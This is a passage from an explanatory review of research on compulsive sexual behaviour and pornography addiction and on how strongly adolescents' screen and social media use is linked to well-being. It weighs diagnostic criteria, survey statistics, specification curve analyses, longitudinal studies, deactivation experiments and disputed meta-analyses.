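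That figure describes time people would prefer not to spend, and most of them would not meet any definition of addiction that requires serious harm. It is consistent with Gunschera and colleagues' clicking experiments, which found little sign of drug-like wanting. Critics of the companies can also use it to make a strong case, without diagnosing addiction, that a company that profits from unwanted use has a reason to make its product harder to put down.

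### From sex addiction to compulsive sexual behavior

Pornography has produced the longest dispute. Patrick Carnes brought the idea of sexual addiction to a wide clinical audience in 1983 with a book based on case reports and theory. The psychiatrist Ariel Goodman later proposed criteria modeled on those for drugs, including tolerance and withdrawal. In 2010 Martin Kafka proposed that DSM-5 include "hypersexual disorder", with pornography as one of its forms. Under his criteria, as reproduced by Zhu and colleagues, an adult had to have recurrent and intense sexual fantasies, urges or behavior for at least six months, along with significant distress or impairment. The adult also had to meet four of five further criteria, including using sex to deal with low mood or stress and repeatedly failing to cut down.

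A field trial found that clinicians could apply the criteria consistently, but the American Psychiatric Association rejected the proposal. *Neurobiological Pathways Linking Compulsive Sexual Behavior Disorder and Psychiatric Comorbidities* (Puszcz, Górski and Pierudzka, 2025) attributes the decision to a lack of evidence about the disorder's mechanisms. Two clinicians can agree that a patient meets a list of criteria even if the list mixes several conditions, such as depression, bipolar disorder and a high sex drive.

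The World Health Organization accepted a different diagnosis, compulsive sexual behavior disorder (CSBD). It requires a persistent failure to control intense, repetitive sexual urges, which must show itself in at least one of four ways:

- sex becomes so central that the person neglects health, responsibilities or other interests;
- the person has tried many times to cut down and failed;
- the person continues despite harm, such as broken relationships or trouble at work;
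- the person continues while getting little or no satisfaction from it.

The pattern must last for an extended period, such as six months, and cause marked distress or significant impairment. A man who watches pornography every evening, enjoys it and neglects nothing else in his life does not qualify, however many hours he watches. Some researchers have proposed ten hours a week as a warning sign, but García-Barba, Castro-Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual and Clinical Profile in Spanish-Speaking Individuals with Problematic Engagement*, note that some recreational users watch as much as people with problematic use.

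ICD-11 classifies compulsive sexual behaviour disorder (CSBD) as an impulse-control disorder, alongside conditions such as compulsive fire-setting and stealing. In *Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour*, Sassover, Kushnir and Weinstein (2024) compare the criteria for CSBD with the six components of addiction. They find that the criteria include salience, conflict and relapse but not mood modification, tolerance or withdrawal.

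The choice of definition changes who counts as ill, so two studies of "sex addicts" that use different definitions could describe largely different people. García-Barba and colleagues interviewed people who had asked for help with online sexual activities and checked them against the definitions of Carnes, Goodman, Kafka and ICD-11. Of those who met at least one definition, only 14.5% met all four, and 29% met just one. Carnes's definition covered 76.8% of this group, ICD-11's 60.9% and Goodman's 27.5%.

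### How many people have a problem with pornography?

The International Sex Survey questioned more than 82,000 people in 42 countries. It put problematic pornography use at between 3.2% and 16.6%, according to Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) in *Quantifying Opponent Process Dynamics in Pornography Use and Masturbation*. The survey also estimated that about 5% of people had compulsive sexual behavior disorder (CSBD), which covers all sexual behavior, and that only 14% of them had sought treatment. In a German survey of 4,633 people, 4.9% of men and 3.0% of women met the criteria for CSBD at some time in their lives.

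With the 90% specificity of the earlier example, false positives alone would come to nearly 10%, so at least some of these questionnaires must be more specific to produce a figure as low as 3.2%. But if the disorder is rare, most of the positive scores behind a figure of 16.6% could be false. Questionnaires also measure different things. *How much online pornography is too much?* compared two pornography scales with different theoretical bases and found that symptoms were much more closely connected within each scale than across the two. The main link across the scales was between impaired control on one and relapse on the other.

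### Moral incongruence

People who believe pornography is wrong and watch it anyway often feel distress at breaking their own rules. The psychologist Joshua Grubbs and colleagues call this conflict moral incongruence, and argue that it leads some people to believe they are addicted when their use is modest. In a nationally representative sample of 2,075 American internet users, which they reported on in 2019, about 11% of the men and 3% of the women agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted to pornography. Agreement was more common among people who were more religious and those who felt more moral incongruence, but also among those who watched more, so moral incongruence was not the whole explanation.

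Disapproving of one's own behavior can also create symptoms that look like impaired control. Suppose two men watch pornography twice a week. One sees nothing wrong with it and has never tried to stop. The other thinks it is wrong and has tried to quit fifty times without success. His failed attempts would give him a higher score on almost any addiction questionnaire, although the first man might find stopping just as hard.

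ICD-11's rule on moral disapproval excludes only people whose distress comes entirely from it, so a devout man who has lost his job through watching pornography at work can still have the disorder. Engel, Kraus and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for Diagnosing and Quantifying treatment outcomes in clinical trials*, advise clinicians to investigate further when someone reports severe symptoms but little pornography use, since moral disapproval may be responsible. They also advise against diagnosing anyone from a questionnaire alone.

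Supporters of the diagnosis can point out that of the 120 people who sought treatment in the study by García-Barba and colleagues, 55.8% were atheists or agnostics and only 15.8% practiced a religion. Religious guilt cannot explain most of these cases, though an atheist can still disapprove of pornography for other reasons, such as how the industry treats women.

Neither moral incongruence nor pornography use explains every harm that people attribute to pornography. Henry and colleagues cite a study in which pornography use was less strongly linked to depression and relationship dissatisfaction after the researcher accounted for how often people masturbated. People who are lonely or unhappy with a partner may masturbate more and also use more pornography.

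### Cue reactivity and the contrary findings

Supporters of an addiction label rely heavily on brain scans. Valerie Voon and colleagues showed sexual videos to men with compulsive sexual behavior and to healthy volunteers. Zhu and colleagues report that the men with compulsive sexual behavior had stronger responses in the ventral striatum, the amygdala and part of the cingulate cortex, all of which also respond to drug cues.

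Mateusz Gola and colleagues tested responses to cues and rewards separately. Men with problematic pornography use responded more strongly than other men to symbols that predicted erotic pictures, but not to the pictures themselves. This fits the incentive sensitization theory, which holds that addiction increases wanting but not liking. A third team, led by Tim Klucken, found a stronger amygdala response to cues but no difference in the ventral striatum.

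The neuroscientist Nicole Prause and colleagues reported contrary evidence in 2015. They used electrodes on the scalp to measure the late positive potential, a brain response that is usually larger when a picture holds someone's attention. Drug users typically show a larger response to pictures of their drug. The 55 people who reported problems controlling their use of pornography had a smaller response to sexual images than the 67 who did not. Prause and colleagues concluded that this was inconsistent with addiction. In an earlier study, they had found that brain responses to sexual images were related to people's sexual desire and not to their hypersexuality scores.

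Gola replied that a sexual picture may be a reward rather than a cue for one, so a weak response could mean that heavy users have grown used to such images. A still photograph may also be dull to someone who watches hours of video. Both replies are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test. If a strong response is taken as craving and a weak one as tolerance, almost any result would support the theory. Gola's own experiment is more persuasive because the theory predicts a difference in the response to the cue but not to the picture.

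Even a consistent difference would not rule out other explanations. Hungry people respond more strongly to pictures of food, and people with a high sex drive may respond more strongly to signs that sex is coming. The studies compared different people at one point in time, so they cannot show whether pornography changed anyone's brain. Engel and colleagues, some of whom are sympathetic to the addiction model, acknowledge that no brain measure can yet show whether treatment has worked.

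Sassover and colleagues tested the missing components more directly. In their first experiment, 43 men watched short films that put them in a good, bad or neutral mood. A bad mood reduced the craving for pornography in the 22 men who scored high for compulsive sexual behavior, whereas it should have increased the craving if the behavior were an addiction. In a second experiment, high scorers wanted to see explicit material, but their desire did not increase as the films became more explicit. In a third, participants gave up sex for ten days, and the high scorers' withdrawal symptoms decreased.

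These results count against the addiction model, but not decisively. In the mood experiment, 16 of the 21 men in the comparison group scored at "moderate risk" of sex addiction on the questionnaire, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect. Watching a sad film in a laboratory is also a weak substitute for feeling lonely at home in the evening. People who join an experiment on abstinence may feel proud of succeeding, which could hide some discomfort.

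Those who favor an addiction label can also point out that gambling, like CSBD, was classed as an impulse-control disorder until psychiatrists moved it. The present classification of CSBD may therefore only reflect how much research existed when the World Health Organization made its decision. They can also argue that ICD-11 classes gaming disorder as an addiction without requiring tolerance or withdrawal, so the absence of these criteria for CSBD is a poor reason to classify it differently. Both diagnoses include impaired control, growing priority given to the behavior and continuation despite harm.

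This is their best argument, and it shows that the boundary between the two chapters is partly a matter of convention. It does not show that pornography acts on the brain as a drug does, or that most people who call themselves addicted to it are ill. The label also makes less difference to treatment than one might expect from the dispute. Zhu and colleagues recommend psychotherapy first, particularly cognitive behavioral therapy, and report that doctors also prescribe antidepressants and naltrexone, a medicine for alcohol and opioid addiction.

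## How strongly is screen time linked to well-being?

Screens could harm young people who are not addicted to them. To test this, researchers have mostly compared how long teenagers spend on screens with how well they feel. Those who spend longer usually feel slightly worse, but researchers disagree about how much worse and whether screens are the cause.

### How one dataset gives opposite answers

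The Millennium Cohort Study follows British children born around the year 2000. When they were about 14 years old, 11,872 of them reported how long they used various screens and answered 24 questions about their happiness, self-esteem and mood. Their caregivers answered 25 more about each child's behavior and emotions.

To get a single result from these data, an analyst has to choose a type of screen use, whose answers to use, and whether to adjust for other differences between families, such as income. Amy Orben, a psychologist then at the University of Oxford, ran thousands of combinations of these choices. The results below come from Orben's thesis chapter *Improving Transparency*, and each is a median β. β is the difference in well-being, in standard deviations, associated with one standard deviation more screen use. Without adjustments, β equals the correlation r.

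| Choice | Option | Median β |
|---|---|---|
| Type of use | Internet at home | −0.070 |
| | Social media | −0.056 |
| | Television on weekdays | −0.043 |
| | Electronic games on weekdays | +0.013 |
| Who rated well-being | The adolescent | −0.046 |
| | The caregiver | About 0 |
| Adjustments | None | −0.068 |
| | Family and personal circumstances | −0.005 |

An analyst who picks internet use, the adolescents' own answers and no adjustments will probably find that screen use is linked to unhappiness, while one who picks games, the caregivers' answers and a full set of adjustments will probably find no link or a slightly positive one. Both could publish without being dishonest, because even tiny links can be statistically significant in samples this large. In the thesis's final chapter, *Discussion*, Orben writes that researchers could have written thousands of papers from the same dataset,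 with results ranging from clearly negative to clearly positive.

### Running every defensible analysis

Specification curve analysis deals with this problem by running all the defensible versions of an analysis and reporting all the results. Simonsohn and colleagues, who devised it, tried it on a paper claiming that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because people take them less seriously. They found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyze the data. Most gave an effect in the same direction as the paper's, but few of the effects were statistically significant, and the results as a whole looked no different from what chance would produce.

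Orben and the Oxford psychologist Andrew Przybylski applied the method to screens in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, which appeared in January 2019. It has four steps:

1. **List the choices.** The US Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey has five questions on mental health, which an analyst can combine in 31 ways and score in two. There are three measures of technology use, and the analyst can adjust for other factors or not. That makes 31 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 372 analyses.
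2. **Run them all.** The British data allowed 603,979,752 analyses, so the researchers ran a selection of 20,004.
3. **Rank the results** from most negative to most positive, and see which choices lead to which results.
4. **Test the whole set against chance.** The researchers removed the link between technology and well-being from the data, drew participants at random from what remained, and reran the analyses. They did this 500 times.

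| Survey | Adolescents | Median β | Median variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey (US) | 74,814 | −0.035 | 0.1% |
| Monitoring the Future (US) | 268,672 | −0.005 | Under 0.1% |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | 11,872 | −0.032 | 0.4% |

The surveys covered 355,358 adolescents. In every survey, all 500 random versions produced a smaller median than the real one, so the link was very unlikely to be a fluke. It was also very small. The figure in the University of Oxford's headline, *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing, new study finds*, comes from the British data.

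The method makes an analyst's choices visible, but it doesn't show which choices are good. The median gives analyses with poor measures the same weight as those with good ones, so if many of the analyses use poor measures, the median will reflect them.

### What 0.4% means

Since variance explained is r squared, 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 (√0.004 = 0.063). The median β in the British data was only about half that size because some analyses gave positive results, which offset the negative ones. Positive and negative results don't offset each other in the variance figure because squaring removes the minus signs.

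A correlation as small as 0.06 can matter. If half of all teenagers are heavy users, and 14% of them are depressed compared with 10% of light users, the correlation between heavy use and depression is 0.06, and heavy use explains 0.4% of the variance. If heavy use caused the difference, it would add four cases of depression per 100 heavy users. The explained variance is tiny because most heavy users are not depressed and many light users are.

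Squaring correlations also exaggerates the differences between them. In *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012*, Twenge (2020) points out that a correlation of 0.20 is twice as large as one of 0.10 but explains four times as much variance.

The 0.4% figure does show that knowing a teenager's screen time would be little help in predicting the teenager's well-being, as one of the researchers says in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing*. This matters to a parent who is tempted to judge a child's mood from a phone's weekly report. But a health minister can't use the figure to work out how many cases of depression would disappear if screen use fell.

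### Television, girls and the wrong controls

The psychologist Jean Twenge had analyzed the two American surveys before Orben and Przybylski did, and reported that screen use was associated with lower well-being. According to Orben's chapter, Twenge and colleagues' result for social media was more negative than the results of about 88% of the alternative analyses. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues responded to the Oxford paper in the same journal with *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020), and Orben and Przybylski replied.

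Twenge objects that the Oxford analysis combined television with social media. Television has a weaker link with well-being, and teenagers have watched less of it since 2010, so television cannot explain why more of them became depressed. Orben can answer that the chapter also reports each activity separately, but those results support Twenge. In the Youth Risk survey, the median association was −0.071 for electronic devices and −0.012 for television. In the British data, social media alone explained 0.9% of the variance, more than twice the headline figure. Twenge's objection therefore holds, although 0.9% is still small.

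Pooling boys and girls can also hide a difference. In *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, a commentary on a later Oxford study of the same name, Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) reported that about twice as many heavy users of social media as light users were depressed in the British data, with the clearest pattern among girls. Orben accepts in the thesis that averages may conceal effects on some adolescents, and names girls as one group to study. In *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms predict each other*, Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) surveyed pupils in Greater Manchester whose average age was 12 at the start. Time on social media correlated with symptoms of anxiety and low mood at r = 0.24 among girls, which is nearly 6% of the variance, and at r = 0.10 among boys.

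The hardest objection to settle concerns the Oxford researchers' adjustments for how close adolescents were to their parents, how distressed the parents were and how the adolescents felt about school. If a girl's late-night scrolling leads to quarrels with her mother that make her unhappy, an analyst who compares her only with girls equally close to their mothers will miss that harm. But if trouble at home came first and led to both the scrolling and the unhappiness, an analyst who ignores it will wrongly attribute the unhappiness to the scrolling. A survey taken at one time cannot show which happened.

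Orben acknowledges that researchers can disagree about some of these adjustments, and therefore reports results with and without them. That is a fair answer for closeness to parents but a weaker one for attitudes to school, because that measure covered how often adolescents felt unhappy there. As Twenge and colleagues say, adjusting for it partly removes what the study was trying to explain.

In the British data, the adjustments reduced the median association from −0.068 to −0.005. Some of that reduction may have come from a change in the sample, because the researchers dropped anyone with a missing answer, which cut the typical analysis from about 11,000 people to 6,600. Whether the British data show a link at all depends largely on the choice of adjustments, but even the unadjusted link was small for adolescents as a whole, explaining only 0.5% of the variance.

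### Potatoes, glasses and heroin

Orben and Przybylski compared technology's link to well-being with the links for other things the surveys asked about. In the Youth Risk survey, the negative link between eating potatoes and well-being was 0.86 times as strong as the link for technology. In the British data, the negative link for wearing glasses was 1.45 times as strong as the one for technology. These comparisons helped make the paper famous.

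Twenge objects that the comparisons were chosen arbitrarily, and reports that in the same data, social media use among girls was more strongly linked with depression than heroin use was. In Orben's own results for the British adolescents, low well-being was linked with technology use about as strongly as with binge drinking (1.02 times the link for technology), marijuana (1.14 times) and having been arrested (0.96 times). Orben concedes in the thesis that such comparisons don't give a clear picture.

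None of these correlations measures how harmful something is to the person who does it, because a correlation also depends on how many people do it. If heroin lowered a girl's well-being by one standard deviation, but only one girl in 200 took it, the correlation would be about 0.07. If an app lowered well-being by a fifth as much, but half of all girls used it, the correlation would be about 0.10, even though heroin did five times as much harm to each user.

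Other comparisons show that a correlation reveals little about causes. In Monitoring the Future, the negative link between listening to music and well-being was 33 times as strong as the link between technology use and well-being. Perhaps unhappy teenagers listen to more music, and they may also use more social media.

Twenge and colleagues also object to measuring the link with a straight line. Many surveys find that light users are better off than both heavy users and non-users, and a straight line fitted to that pattern can be almost flat. This criticism is sound, and it applies to the specification curve because all of its analyses fitted straight lines.

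The preprint *Two common practices that minimize evidence of risks* criticizes researchers for still combining different activities, outcomes and groups. Critics objected that a later paper combined years, ages, countries and technologies. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) replied that the critics had misunderstood the paper, and denied having reported a single result for all years.

### Remembered, recorded and logged time

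Most of these surveys ask adolescents how long they usually spend on screens, which is hard to answer about something people do in dozens of short bursts. Random mistakes hide a link. If the measure is noisy, the correlation a researcher sees is roughly

observed r = true r × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences in use. With a true correlation of 0.20 and a reliability of 0.25, the researcher would see only 0.10.

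Other reporting errors can create a link. Unhappy teenagers may take a gloomy view of everything, including their phone use, and so overestimate the hours they spend on it. This could explain why the link in the British data nearly disappeared when caregivers rated well-being. Another possible explanation is that caregivers may not notice when a child is sad.

Orben and Przybylski therefore turned to diaries, in which adolescents recorded what they did in each 15-minute period of a day. According to REF 2021, the study covered 17,247 people in Ireland, the United States and Britain. Median correlations between screen use and well-being ranged from −0.15 to 0.01 when adolescents recalled their use, but only from −0.06 to −0.01 for weekday diary totals and from 0.00 to 0.06 for weekend totals.

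Jarrett (2019), in *Link between teens’ time on digital devices and lower wellbeing*, reported the researchers' estimate that a teenager would need more than 63 extra hours of screen time a day to feel noticeably worse, which illustrates how small the link is. The estimate assumes that screen time causes the difference in well-being, that the relationship is linear, and that people notice a drop of half a standard deviation. It uses the median result. Orben calculates that with the most negative result, it would take 11 hours and 14 minutes. At that rate, five hours a day would lower well-being by about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.04 at the median rate.

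Diaries may understate the link, because one day is a noisy measure of a person's habits. Twenge and colleagues add that 80% of the variables in the diary study recorded only whether adolescents did something, not for how long. They also dispute how much diaries differ from remembered use. The Irish diaries correlated with remembered use at only 0.18 overall, but the two methods asked about partly different activities. For weekday gaming, which both covered, the correlation was 0.33. It is therefore unclear whether the link is weaker in diaries because they remove a bias or because they add noise.

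Phone logs don't rely on memory and can cover more than a single day, though they can miss use on other devices and don't show why someone opened an app. Logging use does not always produce a weaker link. In their meta-analysis *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development*, Teague, Somoray and colleagues (2026) found that social media had a stronger association with poorer positive development in studies that measured use objectively. Its association with depression was stronger when adolescents or parents rated the symptoms.

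### Following the same young people for years

After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression at a Later Time?* sets out two rival predictions that repeated surveys can test. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt expects heavy use to come before depression, particularly in girls. The psychologist Candice Odgers expects poor mental health to come first and lead to more use.

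Studies that follow the same people over time can separate between-person from within-person differences. A between-person comparison shows whether people who generally use more social media are generally less happy. A within-person comparison shows whether someone who uses more than their own average one year is less happy than their own average the next, which rules out the influence of stable traits such as a lifelong tendency to worry. In a British panel of 12,672 adolescents, Orben found a between-person correlation of −0.13 between social media use and life satisfaction, but a within-person effect a year later of only −0.05.

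Cheng and colleagues surveyed 25,629 Manchester pupils each autumn from 2021 to 2023 and analysed the results with the within-person method. Pupils who spent more time on social media tended to have more symptoms. But when a pupil's use rose above its usual level, their symptoms did not rise a year later. For girls, the upper end of the confidence interval for this effect was about 0.014 standard deviations for each extra hour or so of daily use. Symptoms did not predict later social media use either, so the study supports neither Haidt's prediction nor Odgers's.

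When the news media reported this study in January 2026, Masnick took it to mean that social media does not cause mental health problems "at all", in Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026). That goes too far, because an app that made someone miserable for a week would have little effect on their answers to a survey a year later. The method also cannot detect steady harm. If a girl spends five hours a day on an app year after year and is consistently a little sadder because of it, the model treats her sadness as a stable trait.

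The other study in Masnick's headline followed 100,991 Australian students in grades 4 to 12 from 2019 to 2022. HealthDay's *Moderate social media use tied to the best well-being outcomes in teens* (2026) reports that among girls in grades 7 to 9, the heaviest users had 3.13 times the odds of low well-being that moderate users had, and for boys the figure was 2.25. The difference in percentages is smaller than these odds ratios suggest. If 10% of moderate users had low well-being, 3.13 times the odds would mean that about 26% of the heaviest users did.

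Students who used no social media also did worse at some ages. In grades 10 to 12, boys who used none had three times moderate users' odds of low well-being. Among girls in grades 4 to 6, however, those who used none had the highest well-being, according to Shepparton News. A 17-year-old boy with no social media may have few friends to message, so the result doesn't show that joining Instagram would help him. Similarly, the heavy users may have been unhappy before they began using social media heavily.

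Two smaller studies dealt with that problem by adjusting for earlier mental health. In *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026) followed 1,195 young people in Melbourne with yearly surveys. For each year's social media use, they adjusted for the previous year's use, symptoms, sleep, bullying and parental support. Because these factors were measured before that year's use, adjusting for them was less likely to remove its effects, as Twenge complained the Oxford analysis had done.

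Adolescents who used social media for more than two hours a day were more likely to have high depressive symptoms a year later than those who used it for less than one. The difference was 6.3 per 100 (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9). The risk was 1.29 times as high, which implies rates of about 28 and 22 per 100. If the two groups were equally large, this difference would correspond to a correlation of about 0.07 and explain 0.5% of the variance, close to the figure that Orben and Przybylski thought too small to justify a change in policy. Among girls aged 12 to 13, the difference was 10.8 per 100, though the interval was wide (2.7 to 18.9). The results for anxiety and self-harm were inconclusive overall.

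Shen, Girela-Serrano and colleagues (*Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents*, 2026) followed about 2,350 children in London from age 11 or 12 until they were 13 to 15. Children who used social networks for more than three hours a day at the start had 1.70 times the odds of clinically significant depressive symptoms at follow-up, compared with those who used them for half an hour or less. Those who used them for one to two hours had no clear increase in symptom severity. Poor sleep statistically accounted for 11% to 33% of the links with depression and anxiety, but the researchers measured sleep and social media use at the same time, so poor sleep may have led children to use social media more.

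An unmeasured, lasting trait, such as a family tendency to depression, could produce the Melbourne and London results but not a within-person effect. Steady harm from years of heavy use could also produce those results while leaving the Manchester result at zero. Vijayakumar and colleagues prefer their own approach because a government deciding on an age limit needs to know how many adolescents would be better off, which within-person results do not easily show. Mireille Toledano, one of the London researchers, is more cautious. She says in Imperial College London's *Children’s extended social media use linked to increased depression and anxiety* that there is not enough evidence that social media use by itself harms children.

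Within-person studies don't all agree either. *Social media use and depressive symptoms during early adolescence* (2025) followed 11,876 American children and found the reverse of the Manchester pattern. Children who used more social media than their own average had more depressive symptoms the following year, while differences in use between children were not linked to symptoms after adjustment for family circumstances. A stable trait cannot explain that result, but a change in a child's life, such as a move to a new school, could still increase both social media use and later symptoms.

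Teague and colleagues combined 153 longitudinal studies and found correlations from 0.09 to 0.21 between social media use and problems including depression, thoughts of self-harm and substance use. These correlations correspond to about 1% to 4% of the variance, well above the Oxford figure. Gaming was associated with more aggression (r = 0.16) but also with better attention and self-control (r = 0.10). These correlations can partly reflect stable differences between people, so they don't show that cutting an adolescent's use would reduce their problems by a corresponding amount. Experiments that reduce use test that more directly.

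Hours of use may also be the wrong measure. Cheng and colleagues describe a study of daily reports in which time on social media had no significant effect on adolescents' suicidal thoughts, but these thoughts were more likely on days when they had more bad experiences online than usual and less likely on days when they had more good ones. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* reports that depressive symptoms rose more in young adolescents who reacted strongly to comparing themselves with people who seemed better off, but social media use did not predict the rise. Over 18 months, the study planned in *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* will combine objective records of Australian 10- to 15-year-olds' social media use with reports of what happens to them online and offline.

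## Does cutting screen use improve mental health?

Experimenters can test whether screen use affects mood by randomly choosing who cuts down. The groups then start with, on average, the same family troubles, temperaments and habits, so a later difference in mood most likely comes from the change in use. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) checked how much randomization matters by comparing experimental and survey evidence about the same people. The usual survey methods, including within-person comparisons, gave estimates that were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

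Experiments have their own weaknesses. Most last only a few weeks and recruit adults, many of whom do not cut down as agreed. Participants know whether they have given up an app, and may report feeling better because they expect to. In HealthDay's *One week less on social media linked to better mental health*, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson makes this objection to a study without random assignment, saying its participants "would have known how they were expected to behave". Participants also usually quit alone while their friends stay online.

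### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiments took place before the 2020 US presidential election. Allcott and colleagues, including researchers at Meta, offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. Because everyone agreed to quit for at least a week, the groups' expectations should have differed less than in most trials. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

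| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 standard deviations | 0.041 standard deviations |
| Fall in daily time on the app | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Fall in daily time on all phone apps | 9 minutes | No clear change |

Of the people paid to stay off the app for six weeks, 15 to 20% still used it on a typical day, compared with about 90% of the others. To correct for this, the researchers divided the difference in mood between the groups by the difference in compliance. For Facebook, a raw difference of about 0.052 divided by 0.87 gives 0.060.

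That would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. By comparison, psychological treatments improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram brought a larger improvement of 0.111 standard deviations. This fits the common worry about young women, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

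People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. The experiment therefore compared Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, and provides little evidence about the effects of less screen time. It also excluded anyone who would not give up Instagram for $25 a week, so it provides little evidence about the most attached users.

### Blocking the internet on phones

In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) reduced participants' overall phone use. They asked 467 people to install software that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. One group started immediately, while the other waited two weeks and served as a comparison.

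In the first group, daily phone use fell from 314 to 161 minutes. Mental health improved by 0.57 standard deviations, well-being by 0.46 and performance on an attention test by 0.24. The waiting group did not change until its turn came, and then it improved by similar amounts. Participants spent more time exercising, outdoors and with other people, which may be why the effects were larger than in the Facebook experiment.

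However, the figures are not directly comparable, because Castelo and colleagues divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes, which is small when people's scores are stable. If scores before and after correlated at 0.8, an effect of 0.57 on this scale would be d = 0.36. The researchers also texted participants several times a week to ask how they felt. During the first two weeks, average mood was 6.6 out of 10 in the group with the block and 6.0 in the waiting group (d = 0.33).

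The paper compares the improvement in depression with that from antidepressants, but warns that the participants and treatments were very different. Antidepressant trials also usually subtract the improvement of patients on a placebo, which wasn't possible here because there is no placebo for losing internet access. Expectations are less likely to explain the attention result, although people who expect to concentrate better may try harder.

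Only 266 people set up the software, and 119 kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days. Those 119 improved only somewhat more than the participants as a whole (for mental health, 0.68 against 0.56). Many of the others must therefore have improved too, either because a partial reduction was enough or because they expected to feel better. A third of the original 467 did not complete all the surveys, and those who dropped out had worse mental health at the start.

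### When participants ignore the limit

In 2018 the psychologist Melissa Hunt and colleagues reported that students who limited three apps to ten minutes each per day became less lonely, and that those with high levels of depression became less depressed. Andrea Howard of Carleton University and her students tried to replicate these findings in four experiments, due to appear in *Clinical Psychological Science*. *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the results.

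Researchers recruited 644 iPhone users under 30 for the first three experiments. These participants had been spending nearly three hours a day on social media, and the researchers told some of them to limit it for three weeks, generally to 30 minutes a day. Of the 346 people with a time limit who provided later data, only 10% stayed under 30 minutes a day for even one week. In the fourth experiment, of 229 people, the researchers raised the limit to 60 minutes and sent daily reminders. More than half of those with the limit exceeded it on all 21 days, and only two kept to it every day. In every experiment, well-being improved no more among people given a limit than among those who used social media normally.

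This is good evidence that telling young adults to use less social media does not help them, but weak evidence about what would happen if they did use less. Suppose cutting down improves mood by 0.25 standard deviations, but only 10% of those told to cut down do so and the rest change nothing. Their average mood would differ from the control group's by 0.025 standard deviations. A trial would need about 50,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

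Limits may work better for people who are already unhappy. PsyPost's *Experiment finds limiting social media use can reduce mental health issues* reports that distressed young people who limited social media to an hour a day for three weeks had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety, and slept better. These participants had more room to improve, and perhaps more reason to follow the instructions.

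Many people agree to a limit and then break it, but this doesn't necessarily show that social media has a strong hold on them. Repeated failure to cut down is one of the criteria for addiction, but it applies to people who want to cut down, and Howard describes the participants as not especially motivated to change. Breaking a limit that a researcher chose is more like abandoning a diet that someone else chose. In the phone experiment, 201 of the 467 people never set up the blocking software, which could be a sign of attachment or just of reluctance to do a chore.

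Paying people made a large difference. For $150, most people stayed off Facebook or Instagram on most days for six weeks. Their response to payment does not rule out addiction, since vouchers also help people addicted to cocaine to abstain. Those who left Instagram moved to other apps, so they may have been more attached to their phones than to Instagram. After the internet block ended, phone use in the first group rose again to 265 minutes a day, 49 minutes less than at the start, so the break seems to have weakened the habit without ending it.

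### Why the meta-analyses disagree

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Ferguson, of Stetson University, averaged the results of 27 experiments. The average benefit of using less social media was d = 0.088, and the confidence interval just included zero. Ferguson concluded that the experiments undermined Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge's claims that cutting social media would improve adolescents' mental health.

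Haidt and the researcher Zach Rausch objected in After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* (2024) that Ferguson had mixed trials of several weeks with laboratory sessions in which people looked at social media for as little as five minutes. They also argued that heavy users who quit may at first feel worse because of withdrawal, so short trials could make social media look beneficial. When they split the trials by length, those of two weeks or more showed a benefit from quitting, while those of less than a week showed harm (d = −0.17).

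Matthew Jané, who analyzed the statistics on both sides, objected in *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”* (2024) that Haidt and Rausch had chosen their groups after seeing the results. In *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this* (2024), he added that the benefit falls by about half if the group excludes trials of exactly two weeks and keeps only longer ones.

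In the third part of the After Babel series, the independent researcher David Stein then corrected what he considered errors in Ferguson's data. In one experiment, for example, Ferguson had compared people using social media with people who had to sit alone in a room doing nothing. Changing that result alone made the overall average statistically significant. Ferguson acknowledged some errors in the sample sizes.

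| Analysis | Experiments | Average benefit, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson's original | 27 | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |
| Stein's corrections, with two studies removed | 25 | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.24) |
| Stein, only studies that measured depression or anxiety | 11 | 0.26 (0.13 to 0.40) |
| Haidt and Rausch, two weeks or longer | 10 | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) |
| Jané, the same ten studies | 10 | 0.18 (−0.005 to 0.36) |

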